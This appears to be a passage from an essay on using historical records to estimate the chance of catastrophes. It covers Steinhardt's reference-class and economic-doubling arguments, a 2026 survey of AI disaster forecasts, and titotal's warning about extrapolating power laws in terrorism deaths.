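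One reply is to treat new technologies as a reference class, since Steinhardt finds none that has caused a 1% event. But the class is small. If twenty past inventions were as important as AI, and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them did would be 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Twenty harmless inventions are therefore some evidence against a 10 per cent risk from the next one, but not enough to rule it out.

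Critics could also argue that catastrophes should be counted per doubling of the world economy, not per year. Steinhardt points out that the economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between AD 1 and 1900. If catastrophes come with economic growth, the two periods should have had about the same number of them, and the coming century might have many more. He doubts this, and his strict list supports him, with twelve 1% events between AD 1 and 1900 and four since then. Historians have probably missed some of the earlier ones, which would make the gap larger.

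The historical record can't limit the risk from new hazards, but it can be used to estimate the risk from old ones. If old causes contribute between 0.04 and 0.2 per cent a year, any risk above that has to come from new causes, which people can debate separately. The chance of a century without a 10% event then depends mostly on a judgement about two or three technologies, and people can revise that judgement as evidence arrives.

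Some of that evidence may come soon. The median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Such events would give forecasters cases to count. But some respondents expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the rate of early disasters would overstate the later danger.

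Even a long record of small events may be a poor guide to very large ones. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a power law. Extending that power law to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because it extrapolates far beyond the data and the slope of the power law changed a great deal during the 50 years studied. A slight downward bend in the curve could make the chance a thousand times lower, and a new weapon could make it far higher.
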